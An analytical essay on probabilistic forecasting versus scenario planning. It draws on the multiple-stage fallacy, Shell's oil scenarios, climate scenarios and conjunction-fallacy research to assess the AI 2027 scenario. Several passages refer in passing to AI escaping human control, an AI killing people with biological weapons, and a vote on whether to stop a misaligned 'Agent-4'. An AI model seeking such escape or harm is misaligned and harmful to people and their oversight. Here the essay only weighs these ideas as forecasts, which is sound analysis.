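The same outcome can also come about in other ways. A model can leak through a bribed employee, a hacked supplier or a careless upload, and AI could escape human control without following the plot of AI 2027. If one route has a 27% chance and an independent route has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 42% (1 − 0.73 × 0.80). So when Marcus shows that one route is unlikely, he hasn't shown that the outcome is unlikely.

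*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how adding up routes can also mislead. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one happens. If the true figure for each is 3%, that chance is 26%. A 10% guess seems modest for any one route, so a worried author can make almost any disaster look likely by thinking of more routes.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

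Yudkowsky had warned people about adding details, and he later warned them about being too quick to multiply probabilities. His example was Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

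By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky says this kind of gap arises mainly because people fail to use conditional probabilities. To judge the fifth stage, Silver had to assume that Trump had already won four times, which would obviously make him a stronger candidate than he looked in August. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

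He adds that people forget alternative routes to an event and prefer moderate probabilities. Few people like to say 97%, so someone who wants an event to look unlikely can divide it into more stages. Marcus never lists his eight steps, so it is hard to tell whether he has done this.

If we keep 50% for each of Trump's first four stages and use the market's 74% for the last two combined, his chance in August rises only from 1.6% to 4.6%. To get much higher, the earlier stages have to rise too. For example, invented figures of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 80% multiply to 12%, about the same as Silver's estimate in January. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low forecast in advance may have been reasonable, and attributes the error to the 50% given to each of the last two stages.

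Silver drew a different lesson, blaming the lack of data behind the numbers more than the multiplication. The Advocate quotes him as saying that these early estimates were "educated guesses" that, unlike nearly all of his site's other forecasts, didn't come from a statistical model.

Yudkowsky's other target was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had broken down the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work into a series of steps. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that he had wanted the answer to be higher. He admits that it's hard to take in a surprise that hasn't happened yet, but thinks going through the steps is still better than guessing at the whole. He points out that businesses routinely use this method to estimate how many website visitors will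 buy something. A commenter who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time".

Businesses have a big advantage in making staged forecasts because they can count how many visitors reach each page, while no comparable data exists for the development of superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's case isn't strong either, since he chose Silver's forecast when it was already going wrong. As Kaufman says, settling the matter would take many more examples of staged forecasts, including ones that worked.

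Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, shows that dividing an event into stages can also make a disaster look too likely. Suppose we divide surviving superintelligence for a century into surviving it each year, starting in 2026. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99%. Using the same figure for all hundred years gives a 63% chance of extinction (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), which depends entirely on a number the person made up because it sounded safe.

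Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is mathematically correct, so the official can keep doing it if she estimates each one carefully. For each step, she should imagine reading in the newspaper that all the earlier ones have happened, and ask how likely this one would then be. She should also estimate the outcome directly, without any steps. If she gets 5% one way and 40% the other, at least one estimate is wrong, and looking for the mistake will probably teach her more than averaging the two.

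### Which claims deserve a number

The incidental details of *AI 2027*, such as a company called OpenBrain, can be wrong without making the scenario less useful. *AI 2027* describes its authors as "not particularly attached to this particular scenario". Critics should therefore test its essential claims, the ones a planner would act on.

Which claims are essential depends on who is planning. Here is how our official might sort some claims from AI 2027:

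| Claim in AI 2027 | If it is wrong, what should she change? |
|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research before the end of 2028 | Her deadline, because there is less reason to hurry |
| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs but not a determined foreign state | Perhaps the whole programme, because the company may already be safe enough |
| A stolen model lets a rival speed up its own research | Her budget, because a theft would do less damage |
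| China puts its new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear plant | Nothing |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in 2026 | Nothing |
| The oversight committee votes 6–4 | Nothing |

An intelligence officer who has to watch Chinese data centres would move Tianwan to the top of the list after reading AI 2027. An official can break a scenario into its essential claims and estimate the probability of each, given the ones before. If three claims have invented probabilities of 70%, 80% and 75%, the chance that all three are true is 42%. She can dispute each figure with her colleagues, and forecasters can turn most of the claims into questions with deadlines and grade their forecasts with Brier scores.

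Sorting claims like this also gives authors an easy excuse, because they can call any failed prediction incidental. Making the list in advance avoids this, and it is probably better if the planner makes it, because she has less reason to protect the story.

### Too few surprises

Even if every essential claim in AI 2027 is sound, its dates may be too early. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because the planner imagines each step going as expected. Kaufman thinks listing the steps helps people avoid it. But listing them without probabilities can make people more prone to it.

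Suppose a job has ten steps, and each independently has an 80% chance of taking one month and a 20% chance of taking four. A scenario writer who always picks the most likely next step will describe a job that takes ten months. That sequence is more likely than any other, but it has only an 11% chance. The most likely total, which is also the median, is 16 months, with two steps delayed. It is more likely than ten months because there are 45 ways for exactly two steps to run late and only one way for none to.

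Harms applies this to AI 2027 in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He admires the scenario, and his own most likely version goes only slightly slower, with people losing control mostly in 2028. But he finds it "unrealistically smooth". In the real world, a president might put tariffs on chips, a war might start, or the head of an important company might turn out to be a criminal. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, could speed AI up, but Harms argues that they can't speed it up as much as strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down. He puts the median version of the story later, around 2030 or 2031.

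His asymmetry depends on the timeline already being short. Events predicted for 30 months from now can happen at most 30 months early, but they can happen decades late. If the authors had expected superhuman AI in 2060, a breakthrough could have brought it forward by many years.

Harms also sees why AI 2027 doesn't simply include a war. Adding one would make the amount of upheaval more realistic, but that particular war would probably not happen. He predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast because it left out some unlikely event that did happen. This shouldn't excuse every missed date, but it is a reasonable defence for forecasters who published later medians beforehand.

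The *AI 2027* team mostly agrees with him. A reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay AI into the next decade. The team's answer resembles Lifland's point about startling months. If each shock has a 30% chance, the story leaves out all three, but the chance of at least one is 66% if they are independent (1 − 0.7³). The team says this is partly why its median dates are later than its most likely one.

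However, they don't think every shock matters much. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could add 15–17% or more to the cost of an advanced AI data centre. The team replied that the computing power behind the largest AI model grows about fourfold each year, so tariffs would probably delay progress by a few months at most. On a fixed budget, growth at that rate makes up for a 17% price rise in about six weeks. They accept that a full recession might be more serious.

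Their answer explains the dates but doesn't add any disruptions to the plot. A reader who moves every event in AI 2027 back by two or three years gets a more likely date but still leaves out the war or the crash that caused the delay. Those events would change much more than the schedule. A war over Taiwan, for example, would cut off the supply of advanced chips and make an agreement between Washington and Beijing far harder.

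The official's own programme has the same problem. It will be ready by the end of 2028 if every contract, security clearance and delivery goes as expected, but she has no better reason to expect that than to expect the smooth path in AI 2027. A shock that delays the AI might give her more time, but she may gain nothing if it also delays the hardware for her secure data centres.

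## The case for several scenarios and no best guess

The official could write a second story that includes a war or a market crash, and a third in which AI stops improving. Scenario planners would tell her to write several from the start. Like Kokotajlo and his colleagues, they think a story makes people consider the future more carefully than a number does. But they object to presenting one story as the most likely, because readers then plan for that future and neglect the others.

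### From nuclear war to the oil business

*A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* (Crawford) traces the practice largely to two people, Herman Kahn and Pierre Wack. Kahn worked at RAND from 1948 to 1961, where he studied how a nuclear war might unfold and how people might survive it. He had no series of past nuclear wars from which to calculate a base rate. He later defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes how the technique moved from thermonuclear defence projects into company planning in the late 1960s.

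Pierre Wack and Ted Newland brought scenario planning to the oil company Shell. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), American scenario writers had come to attach probabilities to outcomes, while a French school concentrated on what ought to happen. Wack and Newland wanted neither approach and asked only that a scenario be plausible.

Shell already had a computerised planning system, which looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Managers come to trust them while the world changes little, and then the forecasts fail when a big change makes a whole strategy obsolete. This is a good argument against a single projection, but it is weaker against forecasts that give probabilities, since a forecaster who gives a crisis a 10% chance has at least warned managers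 that it could happen.

Shell had tried something like that too. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) describes a "probabilistic approach" to oil revenues that the company produced in January 1971. The people who wrote it apparently couldn't conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Jefferson, who later became Shell's chief economist, had privately guessed $10 to $12. Probabilities help little when the true outcome lies outside the range anyone has considered, and widening that range is what scenario planners do best.

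### The usual method

Paul Schoemaker was a decision researcher who had spent time with Shell's planners. His 1995 article *Scenario Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, set out a procedure for ordinary managers. Public bodies now use similar procedures. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, publishes a guide that the official could follow for her own programme.

She begins with the decision and the period it covers, in this case whether to fund the protection of American AI models until the end of 2028. Then she lists the driving forces, meaning the trends and events that could change the result. RIVM uses a checklist of demographic, economic, social, technological, environmental and political forces so that people don't list only what they know best. Her list might include the pace of AI research, the skill of foreign spies, the supply of chips and companies' willingness to cooperate.

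Next she ranks the forces by importance and uncertainty. Important forces that are fairly certain go into every story. Wack called these "predetermined elements" and compared them to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. The stories differ in how the important, uncertain forces turn out.

She picks the two most important of these and crosses them, which gives four futures. Suppose she chooses the pace of AI research and the gap between the companies' secret models and the models that anyone can download:

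| | Secret models stay far ahead | Public models are close behind |
|---|---|---|
| **AI greatly speeds up AI research before the end of 2028** | Theft does the most damage, and her programme finishes too late | Rivals speed up without stealing anything, so the programme protects little |
| **It does not** | The programme finishes in time and protects something valuable | The programme works, but a thief would gain only a few months |

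Finally, she writes a short story for each future and tests her plan in it. The plan does well only in the bottom left. Some quick, crude security measures would also help in the top left. The right-hand column is probably more useful to her, because neither AI 2027 nor her own plan had led her to ask whether the secrets would stay valuable. She can also choose a signpost, an observable event named in advance that would show which future she is entering. One might be the release of a public model that matches the best secret models from three months earlier.

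Planners judge scenarios by five criteria, which *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects from the literature. A scenario is plausible if it can happen, however unlikely. It is internally consistent if its parts can be true together, which rules out a story where companies publish their best models and spies struggle to steal them. It is relevant if it bears on the decision, and challenging if it contradicts what the organisation expects. The fifth criterion is that the scenarios in the set must differ in structure, so four versions of AI 2027 with different dates would fail.

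The grid is easy to teach, but it resembles an early experiment that disappointed Wack. At Shell's French company, he crossed the supply of natural gas with the government's policy on oil imports. The four scenarios led only to obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. Wilkinson and Kupers say that such grids were never central at Shell. They attribute the association to Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and later promoted grids as a consultant. Wack thought the value of scenarios came from studying the forces closely enough to learn which outcomes were impossible.

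### What Shell foresaw

In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil-producing countries held back supply and prices rose substantially by the end of 1975. The three A scenarios differed in whether markets dealt with the problem, governments stepped in, or neither acted and an energy crisis followed. In the B family, the world somehow had enough oil.

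Wack's team developed the A family of scenarios by asking what each oil producer wanted. They found that no exporter had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the income. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil, but it would have had to leave the money in a bank, where it would lose value to inflation, so the Saudis would do better to leave the oil in the ground.

The B family of scenarios was meant to show managers what they had to believe to carry on as before. One B scenario, nicknamed "three miracles", required large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for their customers, and no war or accident while the world had no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each province about a 30% chance of yielding enough. Wack used the conjunction rule against his own company's plans, since the chance that four independent provinces would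 all yield enough is under 1% (0.3⁴).

Shell's scenarios, the most famous in business, contained a best guess. Wack calls the A family "the most likely outcome". By 1973 his team regarded the disruption as certain and replaced the B family with two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. Jefferson reports that in May 1973 the planners issued a paper with a single scenario, which they admitted was extreme but urged governments to take seriously.

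The Arab oil embargo came that October. Wack's team had been right about the direction of prices and about who would have the power to raise them, but they were about two years out on the timing and underestimated the size of the rise. In the highest scenario in the January 1973 scenario book, "Energy Crisis", oil reached only $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson recalls that the actual rise was in line with his own guess of $10 to $12.

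It is less clear whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. In an anniversary book, Shell (2013) claims that its decision-makers were "mentally prepared for the worst". Wack writes more modestly that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on them. He thinks the 1973 scenarios did better, although the embargo itself convinced the remaining doubters. Wilkinson and Kupers, who had both worked at Shell and interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team, found no solid examples of the company anticipating events better than its competitors. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, consider the later scenarios less brilliant but far more influential, because senior leaders were more involved in them.

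The scenarios also contributed to at least one expensive mistake. Jefferson says that early work on a future with more coal and nuclear power led Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973. Shell left the business in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

Madureira, a historian of the crisis, credits three men with guessing what was coming: Wack, Newland and James Akins, an American diplomat. Akins gave his warning as a plain prediction. The insight therefore seems to have come from studying the producers' interests, and the contrasting scenarios seem mainly to have helped get managers to listen. Getting them to listen was an achievement, but it doesn't support the rule against naming a most likely future, which Wack himself broke.

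Shell later found the rule hard to keep. By the mid-1970s its planners commonly wrote three scenarios, and managers tended to choose the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 the planners usually wrote two.

### The argument over climate scenarios

Climate scientists had the same argument in public. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, based on four storylines about population, technology and trade. The IPCC called all of them equally sound and gave no probabilities. It then used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

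In *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (Nature, 2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to giving a range of outcomes without probabilities. A city planning a sea wall needs to know whether the top of the range has a one in ten or a one in a thousand chance. If the experts don't estimate this, the city's engineers, who know less, will have to guess. Schneider also showed that treating every case as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then depends on which scenarios and climate models are combined.

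Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (Nature, 2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, but emissions depend on social choices and history can't be repeated. They feared that experts' probability estimates would hide the uncertainty behind false precision.

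Their first point is too broad, since a presidential nomination also happens only once and forecasters can still score many such predictions together. I find the point about choices more persuasive. It is odd to tell a government that high emissions have a 30% chance when its own decision will change that figure. But conditional forecasts, like those Sarma and colleagues recommend for AI, mostly solve this problem by giving a separate probability for each policy.

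Later events favoured Schneider. In *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading* (Nature, 2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters examined RCP8.5, a newer high-emissions scenario with nearly 5°C of warming by 2100. It was designed to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and it required about a fivefold increase in coal use. Yet many researchers, policymakers and journalists presented it as where the world was heading without further action. Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C. Because the scenario had no official probability, readers assigned their own, which was too high. An official figure might also have been wrong, since few experts expected solar power to become so cheap, but people could have debated and corrected it.

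In *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith object to the storylines themselves. They argue that adding detail to a story makes it seem more probable and makes other routes to the same result harder to imagine. A few well-written scenarios can therefore leave people considering too narrow a range of futures, which is the fault Wack wanted to cure. Morgan and Keith prefer projections with probabilities, made for a particular decision-maker. The official, for example, might estimate how many months a thief would gain instead of describing four worlds. She would avoid being swayed by a good story, but she might never have thought of the right-hand column in her grid.

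### Scenarios for AI

In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". They compare this to defence planning, in which American officials prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 even if they think the chance is low, and without waiting for everyone to agree on a figure. Sarma and colleagues want planners to pick AI scenarios that are plausible, consequential and inadequately prepared for, and to set concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

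They add that preparing for the harder cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is good advice for contingency plans, which are cheap enough for a defence ministry to keep dozens. It helps less with a security programme that uses up the whole budget.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios from more than two uncertainties. Its researchers listed 25 factors that might change important decisions and kept nine that seemed fairly independent, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of China. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, commented on the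 drafts. The final stories fall into five families, from "Plateau", where progress is slow, to "Take-off". The team considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, so that readers would take each possibility seriously.

The filtering affects what a reader will believe. The team left out futures where powerful public models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely". A reader of the whole set could easily conclude that public models lead to disaster. The team also dropped company security from the nine factors, treating it as a cause of other factors. That is a sensible choice for a general audience, but it means the scenarios don't systematically vary the one thing our official can control.

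With more factors, there are too many combinations to check by hand. Convergence Analysis, a research group that advocates scenario planning for AI, cites a study whose 14 factors produce more than 15 million scenarios. *Polyscene* (October 2026) uses a computer program instead. An analyst describes the actors, what each wants, and what each can do in which circumstances. The program searches every chain of events up to a chosen length and returns an unranked set of stories, one for each different outcome that satisfies the five criteria.

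Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They described relations as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events per story. Five of the 15 possible pairs of countries were at war in at least one of the eight outcomes the program returned. Three of those pairs exchanged attacks in the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs did.

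Someone picking five pairs at random would include all three real wars only about 2% of the time. But the researchers already knew what had happened, and the starting description listed Iran as hostile to Israel and the United States. A newspaper reader in 2021 might have picked much the same pairs. The story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine also has Ukraine asking Iran for help, but Iran actually supplied drones to Russia. The output also gave readers no reason to worry more about a war between Russia and Ukraine than about the other two it listed, between Russia and the United States and between Iran and Ukraine.

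In a second trial, on shipping routes, the program included the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. It missed that Tesla, Volvo and other manufacturers would then halt European production in January 2024 for lack of parts, an outcome that took more than five events to reach. On the Panama Canal, it found the diversion of cargo but not Maersk's solution of sending containers across by rail, because the researchers hadn't included a railway. Automation saves labour and doesn't favour futures that feel familiar, but like any workshop, it is limited to what people thought to include.

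### Dividing a budget among four futures

Suppose the official has $100 million to spend on her four futures and refuses to say which is likelier. She could spend $25 million on each, but that treats them as equally likely, and each future's share then depends on how many stories she counts. If a colleague splits the top-left future into two stories, one with a war over Taiwan and one without, equal spending on the five stories raises that future's share from 25% to 40% without any new evidence.

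Planners usually look for a plan that works in every future. Convergence Analysis admits that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners must then decide which scenarios are more likely. Those estimates may not need to be precise. If the quick security measures cost $20 million and would prevent $200 million of damage, but only in the top-left future, they are worth buying when that future has more than a 10% chance. If her advisers' estimates range from 15% to 40%, she can buy the measures without settling the disagreement. If they range from 2% to 40%, she needs to find out why the advisers disagree, because some of the estimates fall below 10%.

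She should assign the probability to the box rather than to the detailed story in it, because the story is only one of many ways that future could happen. The four boxes cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities can add up to 100%.

I think scenario planners are right to start with several contrasting futures, because asking first for the most likely one tends to produce an answer like Shell's $2.75 barrel. But I think they are wrong to stop there. A decision-maker should give each scenario a rough probability before she spends money. Otherwise, the layout of the scenario grid or the most vivid story will determine how much weight she gives each one.

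### Do two endings make a set?

Whether the two endings of *AI 2027* count as two scenarios or one depends on the decision the reader faces. They are two scenarios for someone advising the committee that votes on Agent-4, because that vote determines whether humans survive. For our official they are one, because the theft happens before the story splits and her programme is too late in both endings.

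The endings also come close to pairing a good future with a bad one, which Shell's planners learned to avoid. Wilkinson and Kupers explain that readers have "nothing to learn in heaven" and no wish to see hell. The slowdown ending avoids some of this problem because even success leaves a small group with enormous power, which gives readers something to worry about.

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises produce more variety, but they too begin after the theft, and none starts in a world where AI research has stalled or public models have made the theft pointless. To consider those futures, the official would have to read AI 2027 alongside scenarios by people who disagree with it, such as the "Plateau" family from the Centre for Future Generations.

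## Whether detailed stories make people overestimate probabilities

Reading AI 2027 alongside the "Plateau" scenarios could make the official's probability estimates worse. She might raise her estimates of both a sudden acceleration and a long stall without lowering her estimate of anything in between. Psychologists have studied errors of this kind since the 1970s, mostly with stories one or two sentences long. They have good evidence that a story can raise the probability people give to an event, but the size of the increase is harder to establish. The higher estimate may also be more accurate if the old one was too low.

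### Linda and the invasion of Poland

The best-known experiment is about an imaginary woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students at the University of British Columbia that she was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

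Tversky and Kahneman think people judged probability by how closely Linda resembled each description. When told only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Training in statistics reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. When asked to rate probabilities from 1 to 9, 82% of ordinary students rated the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller, as did 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

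AI 2027 persuades mainly by showing how one event causes the next, so a different experiment in the same paper is more relevant to it. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

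Students made the same error about natural disasters. Some of a group of 245 put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2% on average. Others put the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1% on average.

The causal link seems to matter more than the extra detail. In one experiment, 58% of students wrongly thought that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, so that the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. A scenario in which each event explains the next may therefore be more misleading than a list of equally unlikely events.

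None of the forecasters in Istanbul saw both questions, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension of relations without an invasion. But this also means that no forecaster contradicted himself, and the experiment can't show which group was wrong. Perhaps the mention of an invasion made a suspension seem too likely. Or perhaps the forecasters who were asked only about a suspension hadn't thought of Poland, and their estimate was too low. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both kinds of error.

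The gap was also small in absolute terms. The forecasters picked from nine answers, which included 0.1% and 0.5%, so adding the invasion of Poland moved a typical answer up by about one step. The official can't apply the forecasters' ratio to her own estimates, because multiplying a 30% chance of theft by 0.47/0.14 would give slightly more than 100%.

### Imagining an event

The simulation heuristic, which the AI Futures Project warned about, explains why a cause can make an event seem more likely. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it happening. If the official can easily picture an engineer taking a bribe and copying a model's files, theft will seem likely to her. This shortcut is often reasonable, because common events tend to be easy to picture. But a good writer can make an event easy to picture without giving any evidence for it.

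*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 students took part before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

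Carroll also had some of the students explain the event they had imagined, and this made no difference to their predictions. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, readers who feel that the reasoning in AI 2027 convinced them might have been persuaded about as much by just picturing the events.

Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to think it more likely to happen to them. To test whether imagination also changes behaviour, they told some residents of Tempe, Arizona, about the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those advantages themselves. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second. This is a large effect, but subscribing shows that people want cable television,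 not that they think some event is probable.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Cialdini and other colleagues told students that an invented disease was spreading on their campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to.

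A long scenario won't necessarily make its ending more believable. A reader who can't picture how biological weapons would get past ventilation, sensors and vaccines may finish the race ending of AI 2027 less worried about extinction than before. She would be wrong to worry less only because the scene was hard to picture, since an AI might kill people in a way that is difficult for anyone to imagine.

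Imagining an event probably has these effects because people have to treat it as true for a while to picture it. As they do, they ask how well the event fits what they know, but don't ask the same about the alternatives. Any task that requires this can raise their confidence, even if the writing is dull. The effect could therefore be stronger for authors than for readers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues spent many months treating each part of AI 2027 as true to write the next, while a reader might spend an afternoon reading it.

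Experimenters usually weaken the effect by asking people to explain a different outcome as well. This supports scenario planners' advice to describe several possible futures, but adding more stories can create a different problem.

### Parts that add up to more than the whole

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which says that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for each description, which the theory calls its support. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

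s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind. Suppose "a foreign government steals a leading model" has a support of 3 for our official and "no theft" has a support of 7. She will put the chance of theft at 3/10, or 30%. A colleague then divides theft into bribing an employee, hacking a supplier and all other methods. If these have supports of 2, 1.5 and 1, their total is 4.5, and her estimate rises to 4.5/11.5, or 39%. It rises even though she has learned nothing new, because the division reminded her of things she already knew.

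Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking 120 Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Different students judged the whole category and its parts:

| Cause of death | Estimate for the whole category | Estimates for the parts | Sum of the parts | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | Heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other natural causes 33% | 73% | About 92% |
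| Unnatural | 32% | Accident 32%, homicide 10%, other unnatural causes 11% | 53% | About 8% |

In both rows, dividing the event into parts produced a much higher total than the estimate for the whole. The higher total was more accurate for natural causes, because the students had underestimated how many people die of ordinary diseases, but less accurate for unnatural causes. Whether dividing an event into parts improved accuracy therefore depended on how high the original estimate was.

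Philip Tetlock, who collected political forecasts from experts for about two decades, found a similar problem when he had experts imagine many possible futures, using methods like those of scenario consultants. One exercise was about how Canada might break up and another was about the Japanese economy. Tetlock describes them in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, and Econlib (2006) summarises the results. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, they rated almost every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

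The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. Tetlock calls people who draw on many ideas "foxes" and people who apply one big theory to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but according to Econlib, the scenario exercises did the most harm to the forecasts of foxes who specialised in the topic. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to dismiss the strange possibilities.

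The total of 158% must be wrong, because only one of the outcomes could happen. If the exercise had inflated every estimate by the same factor, the experts could have corrected them by dividing each one by 1.58, which would turn 30% into 19%. It seems more likely that the outcomes with the best stories gained the most, and dividing every estimate by the same number would not correct that.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against scenarios. Because Canada stayed together, any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely would look harmful. But in 1995 Quebec rejected independence by only 50.6% to 49.4%. If slightly more people had voted for independence, the same exercise might have looked helpful. Tetlock would need to test many topics, including some where the surprising outcome happened, to show that scenarios usually make forecasts worse.

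The official's grid of four futures gives her some protection, because she would notice if her probabilities added up to 158%. But even if they add up to 100%, she may give too much probability to a future described in a gripping story and too little to those described in a paragraph each.

### Whether people misunderstood the question

Some psychologists think that the students who got the Linda problem wrong were being sensible. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible or believable. Someone who hears a long description of Linda will also assume that it is relevant, but it has very little relevance if the question is only whether one group contains another. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reports that 15 of 18 students in Munich broke the conjunction rule. When asked to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke little German, the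 students gave 39 paraphrases. Only seven were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility".

Hertwig and Gigerenzer then changed the question. They described 200 women with Linda's history and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of the 20 students in one experiment broke the rule, and only 3 of 23 did in another. In a further version, they said that Linda had been picked at random from the 200 women and asked for the "probability" that she was a bank teller. The error rate rose to 67%. They concluded that the word "probability" was a major cause of the errors.

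Tversky and Kahneman had already run a test that avoided the word "probability". They offered students $25 if a sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the beginning. The shorter sequence is the better bet, because the longer one can't appear without it. Yet 65% of those who played for real money chose the longer one, perhaps because its mix of colours was closer to the die's.

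Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the students may have thought only the number of each colour mattered. Under that reading, the longer sequence is the better choice, because the chance of getting exactly two greens in six rolls is 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for exactly one green in five. This could explain some of the bets, but it assumes that a second misunderstanding, unrelated to the word "probability", produced the same error.

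The dispute matters for AI 2027 because people often praise the scenario as plausible. They may mean that its events fit together, and someone can believe that while giving the scenario a 2% chance. The official will probably get a more useful answer by asking her colleagues how many of 100 possible futures include a theft before 2029 than by asking whether the theft is plausible.

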